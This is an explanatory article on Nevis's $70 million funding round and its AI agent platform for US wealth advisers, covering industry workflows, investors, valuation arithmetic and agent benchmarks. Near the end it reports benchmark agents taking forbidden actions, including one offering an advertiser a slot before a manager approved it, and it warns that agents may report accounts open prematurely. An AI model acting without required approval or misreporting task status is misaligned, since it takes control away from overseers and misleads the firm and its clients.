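# Nevis's $70 million funding round and its AI platform for wealth advisers

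## What does a wealth adviser's office do, and why does it need so many programs?

Nevis is a New York company that sells software to wealth advisers, the professionals who plan and manage a household's money, usually for a yearly fee. In October 2026 it announced that it had raised another $70 million from investors. Ben Henry-Moreland and Michael Kitces, in InvestmentNews' *Nevis Raises $70M. Is the Market for an AI Hub Big Enough?* (2026), describe the product as an interface that sits on top of an adviser's other programs and uses their data to run office tasks. Its value depends on what those programs are and how badly they work together.

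### What the firm sells

Many wealth advisers work at a registered investment adviser (RIA), a US firm registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or a state regulator to give investment advice. People in the trade usually use "adviser" for the person, though legal texts usually use "investment adviser" for the firm. An RIA is a fiduciary. Under the SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019), this means it must serve the client's best interest at all times and may not put its own interests first. The firm must remove any conflict of interest or disclose it fully enough for the client to give informed consent.

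The firm manages the client's investments and usually also advises on when to retire, when to claim Social Security, how to keep taxes down and who inherits what. T3 (2026), which runs a conference on adviser technology, and the newsletter Inside Information surveyed 2,906 people in the business. About 56% of them used software for Social Security decisions, 54% for estate planning and 53% for tax planning. T3 (2026) treats the use of a tool as a sign that the firm offers the service, which seems fair. One reason firms have so many programs is that each kind of advice tends to come with its own.

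Clients mostly pay for all this with a yearly percentage of what they have invested. The SEC's *Subscription-based Advisory Fees* calls this the most common method and gives 0.25%, 1% and 2% as typical rates. Envestnet's *Average Financial Planning Retainer Fee Surges 52% Since 2023* (2026), based on a survey of 491 advisers, puts the average at 0.96% where one fee covers both planning and investments. (Envestnet sells software to advisers, and more than half the respondents came through its own outreach.) At 1%, a household with $1 million invested pays $10,000 a year, commonly in quarterly instalments of $2,500. If markets fall and the account shrinks to $800,000, the fee drops to $8,000 a year, even if the household is worried and now calls the adviser every week.

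Under that arrangement, a firm that spends a whole day on a client's forms earns no more than one that spends ten minutes, so clerical work reduces its profit. These are also small businesses. The Investment Adviser Association's *2026 Investment Adviser Industry Snapshot Shows Continued Growth in Demand* (2026) counted 16,544 SEC-registered firms in 2025. Those that focus on individuals had an average of eight employees and managed an average of $424 million for clients. A 1% fee on that amount would bring in a little over $4 million a year, which has to cover wages, rent and software.

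### Who does what

The adviser meets clients and decides what to recommend, supported by staff whose work doesn't directly bring in revenue. The Financial Planning Association's *Client Onboarding Process Template* (2024), a checklist for taking on a new client, divides twenty steps among an adviser, a relationship manager, an operations associate and a front-office associate. Larger firms split the work further. InvestmentNews' *Feathery raises $30 million for its AI workflow automation* (2026) mentions separate staff for client service, trading and "paraplanning", the preparation of financial plans for an adviser to present.

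The third party is the custodian, the institution that holds the client's money and securities and carries out the adviser's instructions. According to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, an RIA that has access to client money, even if only to withdraw its own fee, must with few exceptions keep that money at a "qualified custodian" such as a bank or a brokerage. The account is normally in the client's name. The custodian also sends statements directly to the client at least every quarter, so the client can check the adviser's figures against the custodian's. This arrangement is a good safeguard against theft, but it leaves the most important records about a client in a computer system that the RIA does not control.

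Schwab, Fidelity and BNY's Pershing are the three giants of the custody business. Most RIAs use a single custodian, though Financial Planning's *How should an RIA pick a custodian?* notes that a rising number have two or more. With a second custodian, the office staff have to use a second website with its own forms.

### One new client, from first meeting to funded account

Suppose a couple in their fifties, with $1 million at another firm, write to an RIA and come in to talk. Their messages are in the office's email. Somebody enters them as prospects in the CRM (customer relationship management software), the firm's record of clients, contacts and tasks, along with their phone numbers, children's names and worries. About 91% of respondents in the T3 survey used a CRM, and they ranked it their most valuable software. Orion's Redtail was the most common at about 43% of respondents, as PLANADVISER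 reported, with Wealthbox second at 17%.

Next the adviser uses planning software, such as eMoney or MoneyGuidePro, to work out whether the couple can afford to retire at 62. The software projects income, spending and savings over decades under different assumptions. It needs ages, salaries, debts and account balances, some of which are already in the CRM. PreciseFP's *How a Solo Financial Advisor Reworked His Onboarding Process* describes an adviser who used to type balances and beneficiary details into Wealthbox and again into his planning software. PreciseFP sells forms that remove this double entry, so it had an incentive to pick a bad case. eMoney recommends shifting the typing to clients, who enter their data online before the adviser checks it and builds the scenarios.

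Once the couple are happy with the plan and sign, the work moves to the custodian's website. The custodian decides which forms and information are needed and how many layers of verification apply. If something is missing, the application is "not in good order", which the trade abbreviates to NIGO. InvestmentNews reports that most custodians have given up paper, but manual data entry and weak checks on what staff type into the forms still slow the process down.

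With at least one pairing of programs, part of the couple's record can travel to the custodian automatically. According to AdvisorEngine's *Schwab Openview Gateway*, a single click in AdvisorEngine's CRM opens Schwab's account form with seven items already filled in: name, email address, phone number, date of birth, home address, citizenship and employment. The user then continues at Schwab "as usual". The list doesn't include beneficiaries or the details of the bank account or old investment account that will supply the money.

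Retyping happens inside a single program too. The couple might open a joint account and two retirement accounts, one each, and name the same two children as beneficiaries on several of them. Schwab only began letting advisers enter a beneficiary once and reuse the details for other accounts in the same batch in August and September 2026, according to its *What's New* (2026). Since 2 November 2026, it has refused paper forms for any new account that an adviser can open digitally. It is also preparing direct connections through which firms could submit account openings and money movements from their own software. Much of the typing described here may therefore disappear, at least at Schwab.

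In the Financial Planning Association template, the adviser hands the signed papers to the operations team, which has four hours to check them and send them to the custodian. Staff then enter any corrections the couple made at the signing into the CRM and ask the custodian whether the papers arrived. They create a folder in the document storage system, link the folder to the CRM record and save the forms in it. The office sends a welcome email with a login for the client website and a long personal questionnaire, and enters the answers in the CRM when they come back. Once the accounts are open, the CRM status changes from prospect to client, and the adviser puts the investment plan into effect. The template continues to the annual review, which the office schedules eleven months later.

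Once the money is in place, the office also uses portfolio reporting software, such as Orion, Black Diamond or Tamarac, to show what the couple own and how it has performed. Reporting works fairly well. In Financial Planning's *Advisors using workarounds as total tech integration still a dream*, William Trout of the research firm Datos Insights credits these vendors with building their businesses on data feeds from the custodians, so nobody has to copy holdings by hand. Collecting the fee is also fairly easy, as 79% of the advisers in Envestnet's survey have the custodian deduct it from the client's account.

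Trout estimates that staff often key a new client's details by hand into five or six systems, including the CRM, planning software, portfolio system, document management and billing. If a client moves house, someone has to remember to update the address in every system. The programs can also show different values for the same account because they collect data at different times or calculate differently, and the adviser then spends part of a client meeting explaining which number is right.

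Some information is lost because nobody enters it into any program. Breitenbach (2024), a business coach who wrote the article that accompanies the template, describes a client who called her adviser's office with a question about her workplace pension and explained it at length to the person who answered. When the adviser called back, he knew only that she had called. Nobody had written down what she said, so a better link between two databases would not have helped her.

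### The swivel chair

The industry calls this the "swivel chair" problem, because advisers keep turning from one program to the next, each with its own login and layout. Michael Kelly, who founded a small RIA called Switchback Financial, described it in InvestmentNews' *The trouble with tech integration* (2022). To review a client's home insurance, he took the cash flow figures from the planning software, went back to the CRM, then to the custodian, then to the CRM again for his next task, and then to the planning software to look up the same client again. His programs were connected, but only the client's name and birthday carried over.

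In the survey that accompanied that article, 57% of advisers said poor integration was their biggest problem with technology. The figure is four years old, but advisers still complain about the problem. Gitanjali Kumar, a planner who spent over a decade building such products before becoming an adviser, told Financial Planning that she had meant to run her practice on three or four systems and now uses close to ten. But Chris Chen, who runs a planning firm in Boston, told InvestmentNews that most of his software linked up well enough and that the hard part was fitting it into the way the office works. If Chen is right, any program will be of limited help to a firm that has never settled who does what after a client signs.

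Richer firms hire operations specialists to move data between systems. Trout calls them "human APIs", after the interfaces that programs use to exchange data. Some firms make one program, often the CRM, the master record and route everything through it. Others buy all their software from a single vendor and put up with its weaker parts. Stoy Hall, whose Iowa firm has 27 clients, dropped most of his specialist software and went back to Excel, which he admits is less efficient.

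Henry-Moreland and Kitces argue in InvestmentNews that the obstacle to putting everything on one screen is commercial rather than technical. Every vendor, whether it makes a CRM, a portfolio system or a custodian's website, wants its program to be the one the adviser keeps open all day, because that program can get more of the firm's budget than one that supplies data to another vendor's screen. So each vendor adds dashboards, task lists and links to the other programs. The adviser ends up paying for two or three programs that can produce the same report, and has to decide which one to use.

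Custodians have another reason to offer software. They rarely charge advisers for custody and instead earn money from client assets, largely through interest on uninvested cash. *Latest News in Financial #AdvisorTech* (2026) gives the example of an RIA with $100 million in client assets and a 1% fee. The firm might spend $20,000 to $50,000 a year on all its technology, while a custodian that earns 0.1% on the same assets takes in $100,000. The custodian can afford to give software away to attract assets, but a company that depends on subscriptions can't. Altruist, one of the newer custodians, gives away its portfolio tools.

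Ainslie Simmonds, then president of Pershing X, a technology unit of the bank BNY, said in 2022 that anyone who expected to control the software on an adviser's desktop was "completely out of their mind", but many companies have tried since.

### Language models, notetakers and agents

The change since 2022 is the arrival of language models, programs that have learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next and can therefore write, summarise and answer questions in ordinary language. They appeal to advisers' offices because so many of the facts about a client arrive in emails and conversations, and earlier software could do little with those facts until a person had typed them into the right boxes. Their weakness is that they produce likely text, which is sometimes wrong.

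Advisers met the technology mainly through AI notetakers, which record client meetings, summarise them and draft the follow-up, such as an email to the client or a task list for staff. In March 2026 about 43% of respondents to the T3 survey used one, and Bob Veres, one of the survey's two compilers, guessed that the true figure had already passed 60%. Two products, Jump and Zocks, led the category, as Financial Planning's *Jump, Zocks top category as AI note-taker adoption soars* (2026) reported.

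An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of steps in other software to finish a task. Offices have long had simpler automation that follows fixed rules, such as changing a person's status from prospect to client when the account opens, but it only handles cases that someone foresaw. Suppose the couple's application comes back because a child's date of birth is missing. A member of staff would look in the CRM, find nothing, search the email, find the date in a message from March, type it into the custodian's form and send the form again. Nobody wrote a rule for that sequence. An agent is supposed to work out the steps as it goes, so it could take over this work of moving information between programs, provided it can log in to all of them.

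Nevis was still mostly a tool for notes and meeting support at its previous funding round, in late 2025, according to InvestmentNews. It now offers what the industry calls an AI operating system, meaning one program from which an adviser runs all the others. It isn't an operating system in the computing sense. The CRM, the custodian's website, the email and the file storage all stay in place underneath it.

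## Who founded Nevis, who invested, and on what terms?

On Monday 26 October 2026, Nevis announced that it had raised $70 million in a Series B, a start-up's second large sale of shares to venture investors. EQT Ventures, the venture arm of the investment firm EQT, led the round. A lead investor normally negotiates the price that the others pay. Charles Schwab, the custodian, and QuantumLight, a venture fund set up by Revolut's founder Nik Storonsky, invested in Nevis for the first time. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Nevis raises $70M to expand its AI platform for wealth advisers* that the existing backers, Sequoia Capital, ICONIQ and Ribbit Capital, also invested more. The amount each of the six invested in the round is not public.

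Carolina Brochado, the head of EQT Ventures, joins Nevis's board. Her colleague Kaushik Subramanian becomes a board observer, according to a Morning Tick article reprinted on *Nevis Wealth*, a page on the jobs site Simplify. Observers can usually attend meetings but not vote. Nevis plans to spend the money on more features for its agents, connections to more custodians and wealth software, and hiring for its product and sales teams. The connections may matter most, since an agent can't open an account with a firm's custodian unless it has access to the custodian's system.

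The news came a day before Schwab's annual conference for advisers opened in Boston. The conference was expected to draw more than 6,000 people (Rogers, 2026, *Schwab IMPACT 2026 set to kick off in Boston*), including many of the people Nevis wants to sell to.

### From Revolut to New York

The three founders met at Revolut, the British digital bank. Boidock's *Bringing AI to Wealth Management* gives the fullest account of their time there, but its publisher, Sequoia, owns part of Nevis. Ivan Chalov, a former trader at an investment bank, joined Revolut as a data scientist and rose to run its consumer business. Philipp Burda ran its work on financial crime, then data science for the consumer product, then its generative AI products. When Mark Swan joined in the summer of 2021, his manager had already left, and halfway through his first day Chalov told him that he now reported to Chalov. Swan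 later led global strategy and operations.

The idea for Nevis came from a project Swan led at Revolut that used early OpenAI models to automate back-office work. Grigera Naón (2026) writes in *Former Revolut execs raise $70 million to tackle a looming financial advisor* that Swan saw an opening to build similar tools for older financial firms that might struggle to make their own. He settled on wealth management because advisers had so much clerical work spread over so many programs.

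None of these accounts mentions any of the three founders working as a wealth adviser. ICONIQ's *Partnering with Nevis* says Swan spent "years" early in his career as an investor evaluating and partnering with wealth management companies. That is hard to reconcile with his age, which Bloomberg's *Sequoia Bets on AI Startup to Ease Wealth Advisers’ Grunt Work* (2025) gave as 27 in December 2025, making him 22 or 23 when he joined Revolut. Boidock mentions a year as an intern at Generation Investment Management, Al Gore's investment firm, before university. The founders clearly did have experience building software inside a regulated bank, and they spent the months after their first funding interviewing advisers.

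Accounts differ on how the three founders left Revolut. Grigera Naón says they left together. Boidock says Swan left alone in the spring of 2024, and the other two followed only after he had raised money that September. Boidock's account is probably better because it gives dates and comes from the firm that invested.

Sequoia led the first round, a $5 million seed. A talent scout at Sequoia had put Swan on a list of people who might start a company, and later suggested him to two partners, George Robson and Luciana Lixandru. Robson had worked at Revolut until 2020. (Tech Funding News, also on Simplify, says Lixandru had too, but Boidock says this only of Robson.) Sequoia was betting mainly on Swan, since his co-founders still had jobs elsewhere and the product did not yet exist.

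Nevis's December 2025 press release says the next round came "less than a year" after the seed, but the gap is longer than that if the seed was in September 2024 and the next round in December 2025. Sequoia's company page also dates the partnership to 2024. The most likely explanation is that the second deal closed some months before Nevis announced it.

The founders first planned to sell in Britain. Robson and Lixandru pushed them to look at bigger markets where companies were adopting AI faster, and the founders concluded that American advisers had the same problems and would be more willing to try something new. Swan then sold the product largely in person. He flew to California to meet Jim Rivers, the president of United Capital, for coffee, and the meeting extended to several days. He also drove four hours across Florida for a half-hour appointment with Brad Goodman of Apollon Wealth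 Management. Both firms became customers.

Nevis worked without publicity until 1 December 2025, when it announced a $35 million Series A from Sequoia, ICONIQ and Ribbit. Lixandru joined the board as part of the deal. Swan told Bloomberg that AI will not replace the adviser: "I fully will die on that hill." The company had about 30 staff then, according to Morning Tick. That month it also bought Ledra AI, a start-up that made conversational voice software. Nevis now has about 70 staff and a second office, in London. The London office does not necessarily mean a return to the British plan, because all the customers named in the company's two funding announcements are American.

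### What the $70 million bought

The three rounds add up to $110 million. The investors' share of the company depends on its valuation, which Nevis has not disclosed. The $500 million figure for the Series B comes from Grigera Naón's article in Fortune, which attributes it to one person "familiar with the matter" who asked not to be named. Several other outlets have repeated the number, but those that give a source cite her article, so the repetition doesn't confirm it. The $200 million figure for the Series A comes from a report by Biz Carson of Bloomberg, which the newsletter Ben's Bites summarised.

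A start-up's valuation can be pre-money, meaning the price put on the whole company before the new cash arrives, or post-money, meaning that price plus the cash. For example, Almazora (2026), in *Pave Finance secures $15 million in oversubscribed series A*, reports a round of just over $15 million at $100 million pre-money, so Pave was worth about $115 million afterwards and the new investors got about 13% of it. Grigera Naón doesn't specify whether a valuation is pre-money or post-money, and neither does the summary of Carson's report.

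If Nevis's $500 million valuation is post-money, the Series B investors bought 70/500, or 14%, of the company. If it is pre-money, Nevis was worth $570 million after the deal and they bought 70/570, or 12.3%. Grigera Naón's wording, that the round "puts" the valuation at $500 million, slightly favors the post-money reading, and reporters usually mean post-money when they give a single number. By the same calculation, the Series A investors bought 17.5% if the $200 million valuation was post-money and 14.9% if it was pre-money.

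The ambiguity changes the ownership figure by only a couple of percentage points, but it matters more for how far the price has risen. Tech Funding News divided $500 million by $200 million and got a rise of 2.5 times in under a year. But a post-money valuation includes the cash investors have just put in. If everyone had still thought Nevis was worth $200 million in October, the new money alone would have raised the post-money valuation to $270 million. A fairer comparison is between the value of all the shares just after the Series A and the value of those same shares just before the Series B.

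| If the $200 million was | and the $500 million was | Value after the Series A | Value before the Series B | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| post-money | post-money | $200 million | $430 million | 2.15 times |
| post-money | pre-money | $200 million | $500 million | 2.5 times |
| pre-money | post-money | $235 million | $430 million | 1.8 times |
| pre-money | pre-money | $235 million | $500 million | 2.1 times |

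The value of each Nevis share probably rose to a little over twice its earlier level between the rounds, and the popular figure of 2.5 times is the top of the range. This estimate assumes that Nevis created no new shares in that time. If it issued some to staff or to the owners of Ledra, each existing share gained less. A doubling within a year is still a steep rise, though much smaller than the more than 25-fold revenue growth that Nevis reports for 2026.

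If the valuations in both rounds are post-money, the shares that existed before the Series A fell to 82.5% of the company after that round and about 71% after the next. If the valuations are pre-money, those shares now make up about 75%. They belong to the founders, Sequoia (for its seed investment) and probably early staff. How they are divided depends on the price of the seed round, which isn't public, so the founders' stake can't be calculated.

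The other terms are not public either, and they can matter as much as the price. Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything if the company is sold. If all $110 million invested carries that right in its simplest form, a sale of Nevis for $110 million would leave the founders and staff with nothing. The headline valuation does not reflect this, because it is the price of the newest and best-protected shares multiplied by the total number of shares.

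### The investors' other interests

Several of the investors knew the founders, or their old employer, Revolut, before they invested. Storonsky was the founders' boss there. Ribbit was an early backer of Revolut, as Nevis's own release points out, and Robson at Sequoia is a former Revolut employee. People who had watched the three founders at work knew more about them than a stranger would, which is useful when there is no product to look at. But they were also more likely to hear about the company and to think well of it, so the number of investors is weaker evidence than it would be if six strangers had each reached the same view.

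EQT Ventures is the closest to an outsider. It had no earlier stake in Nevis, and the reports on the round mention no link to Revolut. That makes the $500 million more believable as a price than if Sequoia had led the round, because an existing investor gains on paper whenever the valuation of its older shares goes up. (The existing investors had, on the other hand, seen how the business was doing from the inside, and they chose to buy more.)

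EQT describes EQT Ventures as an early-stage fund that works with founders from the seed round onwards, but it first invested in Nevis in the third round. EQT also has some interest in good relations with wealth advisers, since it sells funds to individuals through distribution partners. However, the fund that EQT (2025) announced in September 2025 is for investors in Europe, while Nevis's customers are in the United States. Brochado has promised Nevis access to EQT's "network across wealth management and financial services".

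ICONIQ is a venture investor that also manages money for very rich families, so it does the kind of work that Nevis automates. In its statement on the Series A, ICONIQ wrote that it had seen "firsthand" how old tools limit what advisers can do. This experience gives it a better basis than most investors have for judging the product. But ICONIQ doesn't say that its own advisers use Nevis, and it cites strong "early customer results" without giving any.

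Schwab has the most complicated position because it is both an investor in Nevis and the custodian for many of the firms that Nevis sells to. Almazora (2026), in *AI operating system race heats up as Nevis raises $70 million*, calls it a "strategic investor", meaning a company that invests to help its own business as well as to earn a return. According to MarketScreener's report, which Simplify reprints, Schwab and Nevis will work together on the tasks that advisers most want automated and on deeper connections to Schwab's systems. Nevis's agents open accounts at both Schwab and Fidelity, one of Schwab's main competitors, so Nevis has to work well with both. An adviser who keeps client money at Fidelity might reasonably ask whether the Schwab connections will improve first. The size of Schwab's stake is not public, and the reports on the round mention no board seat for it.

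Schwab also bought a minority stake in the estate planning company Wealth.com in April 2025, again without disclosing the terms (InvestmentNews, *Schwab takes strategic minority stake in Wealth.com*, 2025). Two days after the Nevis announcement, *Schwab offers $4,800 credit to cover Claude enterprise seat cost for RIAs* (Cohen, 2026) reported that Schwab would give advisory firms credits towards Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The credits apply to a plan with a 20-user minimum, which most of Schwab's advisory firms are too small to meet.

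Focus Financial Partners, a network of advisory firms, chose Nevis as its AI platform in October and called the deal a "significant investment in Nevis' wealth management technology". Focus is a customer and isn't among the shareholders that Nevis has named, so the phrase seems to mean that Focus is spending a lot on the software.

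## How does the software do the work?

Focus will use Nevis first to open accounts and take on new clients. Justin Ferri, Focus's chief operating officer, told Cohen (2026), in *Focus adds Nevis as advisor AI tools face potential overlap*, that much of the early work is connecting Nevis to the custodians, CRM, portfolio software and planning software that the firm's advisers already use. All of Nevis's other functions depend on those connections.

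### Connections and the shared store of data

ICONIQ lists six kinds of program that Nevis takes data from: CRM, portfolio reporting, planning, custody, communication and file storage. The CRM supplies names, family details and open tasks. The custodian supplies balances and the status of applications, and the email and files contain most of what the client has said or signed.

Some connections only let a program read data, while others also let it make changes. Reading is enough to show an adviser the couple's balance before a meeting. Opening an account requires permission to make changes, and the custodian decides who gets it. Such software usually submits data through an API. If there isn't one, an agent can operate the custodian's website by clicking and typing as an employee would, but a page redesign can break the process. Public descriptions of Nevis don't specify which method it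 uses at Schwab or Fidelity.

The data from all these programs goes into what ICONIQ calls a "unified data layer", a shared store of client data. Matching the records is harder than copying them. The software has to work out that "Bob" in an email, "Robert" in the CRM and the holder of a certain account are the same person, and it needs a rule for records that disagree. If the CRM has one address and the custodian another, a carefully designed system keeps both, with their dates and sources, until someone resolves the conflict. Such conflicts will be common. Aaron Steinberg, a consultant who advises RIAs on AI, told Cohen (2026), in *AI tech stack overlap tests RIAs as Focus adds Nevis to Jump*, that most firms' CRM data "is not in good shape".

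ICONIQ also writes that this store "becomes the firm's system of record", meaning the copy treated as correct when two programs hold different data. That is a larger role than the interface with a "sprinkling of AI agents" that Henry-Moreland and Kitces describe in InvestmentNews. If Nevis holds the record, staff change the couple's address there when they move house, and the CRM becomes a copy. If Nevis is an interface, the new address has to reach the CRM, or the firm's record will be wrong.

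The interface account fits the evidence better. Kitces and Henry-Moreland (2026), in *AI notetakers roll out new capabilities to defend through expansion*, explain that the CRM normally has the authoritative role because it holds the documentation a firm keeps for compliance, its task list and its knowledge of each client. Focus is connecting Nevis to a CRM it already has. AlTi, another wealth management firm, chose Nevis partly because it works with existing internal systems, according to Private Banker International. And Nevis can't be the system of record for what clients own, since the custodian keeps that record. ICONIQ's description could still be true of contacts, notes and tasks at a firm that gives up its old CRM. (Both sides have an interest here. ICONIQ owns part of Nevis, and Kitces works for Focus Partners Wealth, one of the firms now getting the software.)

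### Meetings, emails and plans

The most detailed public account of the meeting features is *Nevis accelerates advisor productivity with Claude*, a customer story from Anthropic, which supplies the language models. The software transcribes the conversation, and a model corrects speech recognition errors and writes a summary. Smart Tasks then creates tasks, each with a title, a description, subtasks and the person responsible. Smart Emails uses past meetings to draft a follow-up email in the adviser's style. After an hour with the couple, the adviser might have a page of notes, a task for the operations associate to get the old firm's account statements, and a draft email thanking the couple for coming.

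Before a meeting, the software condenses notes, emails and account data into a short brief about the client. The Wealth Mosaic, a directory of software for wealth managers, also lists a search function that covers all of a firm's connected systems. Such tools generally find the relevant passages and give them to a language model, which uses them to write an answer.

Planning is a newer part of the product, and outsiders know less about it. Stanciuc reports that Nevis's agents prepare plans, and Swan has written on LinkedIn that advisers use Nevis to build them. Neither explains whether Nevis calculates the couple's retirement income itself or sends their details to a program such as eMoney. If the plan assumes that $1 million grows at 5% a year for ten years, a calculator gives $1,628,895 every time. A language model working without one will often give the same figure, but the adviser would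 have to check it, and a full plan contains hundreds of such figures.

Nevis's product has widened quickly, though its marketing was ahead of the product at the start. The company's December 2025 press release on Business Wire listed opening custodian accounts among the things it streamlined. A month later, Henry-Moreland and Kitces noted that it was still mostly a meeting tool, in a column reprinted as InvestmentNews' *Nevis raises $35 million to eliminate advisors' admin work* (2026). Anthropic's account supports them, since the three main features it describes produce notes, tasks and emails. That account probably dates from around Nevis's Series A, because it gives the same figure of $50 billion in client assets that Nevis used then. In it, Swan says he expects Claude to make "fully autonomous operational pipelines" possible.

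By October 2026 Almazora listed CRM, planning and custodial workflows alongside the meeting features. The best evidence that this wider platform exists is that Focus, which already had Jump for its meetings, bought Nevis for account opening. But Focus was still connecting its systems at the time, so it had no results to report. Swan has argued on The WealthStack Podcast that voice may become a more natural way for advisers to use their software, which could explain why Nevis bought Ledra AI.

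### Workflows, agents and the models underneath

A workflow is a set list of steps with conditions attached, such as the Financial Planning Association's twenty steps for a new client. An agent can do the steps that need judgment, such as reading a client's email. But the list itself doesn't need a language model, because a firm wants the same steps in the same order every time, and fixed rules are enough for that. InvestmentNews' *Jump and Zocks raise dueling series B funding rounds* makes this point about notetakers, saying that creating and managing workflows arguably isn't a job for AI at all.

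Zeplyn, one of Nevis's rivals, has described a sensible compromise between AI agents and fixed rules. Almazora reports that Zeplyn's agents interpret information and choose the next step within set limits, while fixed rules validate the data and update other systems. The workflow pauses wherever the firm wants a named person to approve the next step, and it keeps a history of what happened. Nevis may well work similarly, but there seems to be no public description of how it divides the work between agents and rules.

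Nevis didn't build its own language model. InvestmentNews' *Anthropic debuts Claude For Advisors* (2026) reports that Hazel, Slant and Jump didn't either, and that adviser software generally runs on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Training a comparable model would probably cost far more than the $110 million Nevis has raised, and it would bring little benefit, because reading a rambling email takes much the same skill in wealth management as in any other business. A company that uses another company's model can also switch when a better one comes out.

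The software company adds the screens, the prewritten instructions for the model, the connections and the stored data. It often also adds calculators for arithmetic and fixed rules for checks that must never vary, such as rejecting a birth date in the future.

Nevis selected Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, according to Anthropic. Both models are now old, and Nevis may have replaced them. Nevis found that they invented facts less often than comparable models and followed long instructions more closely. They could also process a whole meeting transcript at once, while other models needed it in pieces. If a husband says early in a meeting that the couple will sell their house and his wife later says they won't, a model given only the first piece will record a decision they never made.

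Nevis uses Pydantic AI for its meeting features. This programming toolkit lets developers require a model's output to fit a set structure. It can ensure that a date field contains a date, but not that the date is correct.

### Opening an account, step by step

Little is public about how Nevis opens an account. The Wealth Mosaic's profile mentions automated "data collection and submissions", and Steinberg describes Nevis as "moving an account from application to open". The twelve steps below therefore show how software of this kind generally opens accounts, using the couple from the first section, who want a joint account and two retirement accounts.

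| Step | What suits it | What a person should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Work out which accounts the couple want | Language model, from the meeting notes | Adviser confirms |
| 2. Gather the details the firm already has | Rules for CRM fields, language model for emails and scans | |
| 3. Find the gaps | Rules, from the custodian's list of required items | |
| 4. Ask the couple for what is missing | Language model drafts the email | Staff read and send it |
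| 5. Record their answers | Language model, then rules to check the format | Staff settle contradictions |
| 6. Choose the forms | Rules | |
| 7. Fill them in | Rules | |
| 8. Check the finished application | Rules for blanks and mismatches | Staff approve it |
| 9. Get signatures | Electronic signature software | The couple sign |
| 10. Submit | Rules | |
| 11. Handle a rejection | Language model reads the reason and proposes a correction | Staff approve the correction |
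| 12. Confirm that the account is open and update the CRM | Rules | |

A program can find most gaps with rules because the custodian knows in advance what information it needs. US law requires a financial institution to obtain and verify information that identifies each person who opens an account. The standard notice on E*TRADE's application form lists name, address and date of birth, and a driver's licence as something the firm may also request. The program can compare such a list with the CRM and report that the daughter's date of birth is blank.

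Some gaps are harder to see. Suppose the form requires percentages, but the meeting notes say only that the couple want the money "split between the kids". A language model could easily enter 50% and 50%. That is the most likely reading, but the couple may have meant to leave more to the child with a disability, so the agent should ask. It also helps if the software attaches the source sentence to each value, so that the person approving the application can check it in a few seconds.

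Once the answers are in the right fields, filling in forms only requires copying them. InvestmentNews notes that programs such as Skience and Docupace could already copy client details from a CRM into a custodian's digital forms. Having an agent retype the same details through a language model adds a chance of error without any benefit.

The most important approval comes just before the couple sign, because they may have to sign again if a mistake is found afterwards. AdvisorEngine's *Client-led Account Opening (Schwab)* describes a process in which the client enters the details and submits them to the adviser, who sees the application before taking it to Schwab and opening the account.

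If the connection fails just after the agent submits the application, the agent can't determine whether the custodian received it. Submitting it again may create a duplicate, so the software should first check the application's status with the custodian.

Suppose the custodian rejects the wife's application because the form has "Kate" and her driver's licence has "Katherine". An agent can read the reason, find the scan of the licence in the firm's files and propose the correction. An employee approves it, and the wife signs again if the custodian requires it. If the custodian rejects the corrected form for the same reason, the agent should stop and pass the case to a person.

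The agent should change the CRM status from prospect to client only when the custodian confirms that the account exists. After submitting the form, it might well report the account as open too early, because its context contains a lot of text about opening an account.

### How errors add up

If each of the twelve steps succeeds 99% of the time, and errors are independent and go uncaught, all twelve succeed about 89% of the time (0.99¹²). If each step succeeds 95% of the time, that falls to about 54%. A firm that opens 200 accounts a year would have about 23 faulty ones in the first case and 92 in the second. To get 99% of accounts right without any checks, each step could fail only about once in 1,200 attempts.

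Checks raise the success rate considerably. Suppose each step succeeds 95% of the time and a check catches four of every five errors, which staff then fix. The success rate rises to 99% for each step, and from 54% to 89% for the whole job. A single review of the finished application does about as well, raising the rate for the whole job to 91% if it catches four in five faulty applications. The custodian also catches some errors, such as a missing birth date, but it will accept a form that gives the son 60% instead of 50%.

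Retries can help even more. If the software detects every failure and a second attempt also has a 95% chance of success, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time and the whole job 97%. Both conditions are hard to meet, because the software often doesn't detect its failures and a second attempt may go wrong for the same reason as the first. An agent that misread the couple's email will probably misread it again, and so will a second model that reads only that email. Checking the form against a driver's licence is better because the licence is a separate source.

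Assuming that failures are independent is also pessimistic in one respect. If all the failures fell on the same awkward 5% of applications, such as those involving a trust or a recent divorce, the other 95% would go through without error. That would be much better for a firm, because staff could learn to handle the awkward cases themselves.

### What tests of agents have found

No public test measures how well Nevis or any of its rivals can open accounts at a custodian. The closest evidence comes from simulated offices and banks.

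*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a working day in a simulated organisation, with email, chat, a calendar and colleagues played by another language model. Its 100 tasks cover 60 occupations. They are technically easy but difficult because the agent has to know whose approval it needs or what it may tell a customer. The paper tested eleven models, some at two levels of reasoning effort, with three runs per task. The best agent, Astra 6.2 at its highest effort, completed 68.2% of tasks on a single run. It completed 84.0% at least once in three runs and 50.0% all three times.

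If the agent's failures had been independent, it would have succeeded at least once on about 97% of the tasks and all three times on only 32%. So the failures cluster on particular tasks, and retrying helps less than this calculation suggests. Retrying would help even less in a real office, where some mistakes can't be undone. In one task, the agent offered an advertiser a new slot before the sales manager had approved it, then tried to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser had already read the email.

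On average, the agents passed 92.8% of the checks whose difficulty was technical, but only 61.3% of those that called for discretion or fairness. With more reasoning, they omitted required actions 30% less often, but took forbidden actions only 10% less often. This suggests that better models will improve the agents' form filling faster than their judgment about when to wait for approval. The results are less damning than they look. The tasks are harder than average office work, since at least one of four models had failed each one while the researchers were building the test. And when 54 professionals did the same workdays, the average agent beat them on everything except discretion, where it did no better.

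*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tests AI models on work closer to the custodian's side of the business, with 50 tasks at two simulated banks, such as paying off a loan or dividing assets among partners. Four models from Google, Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI tried each task eight times. They met every requirement in 34% to 55% of attempts on tasks where they received all the instructions at the start, and in 36.5% to 44% on tasks where a simulated bank employee could answer questions and change the instructions along the way.

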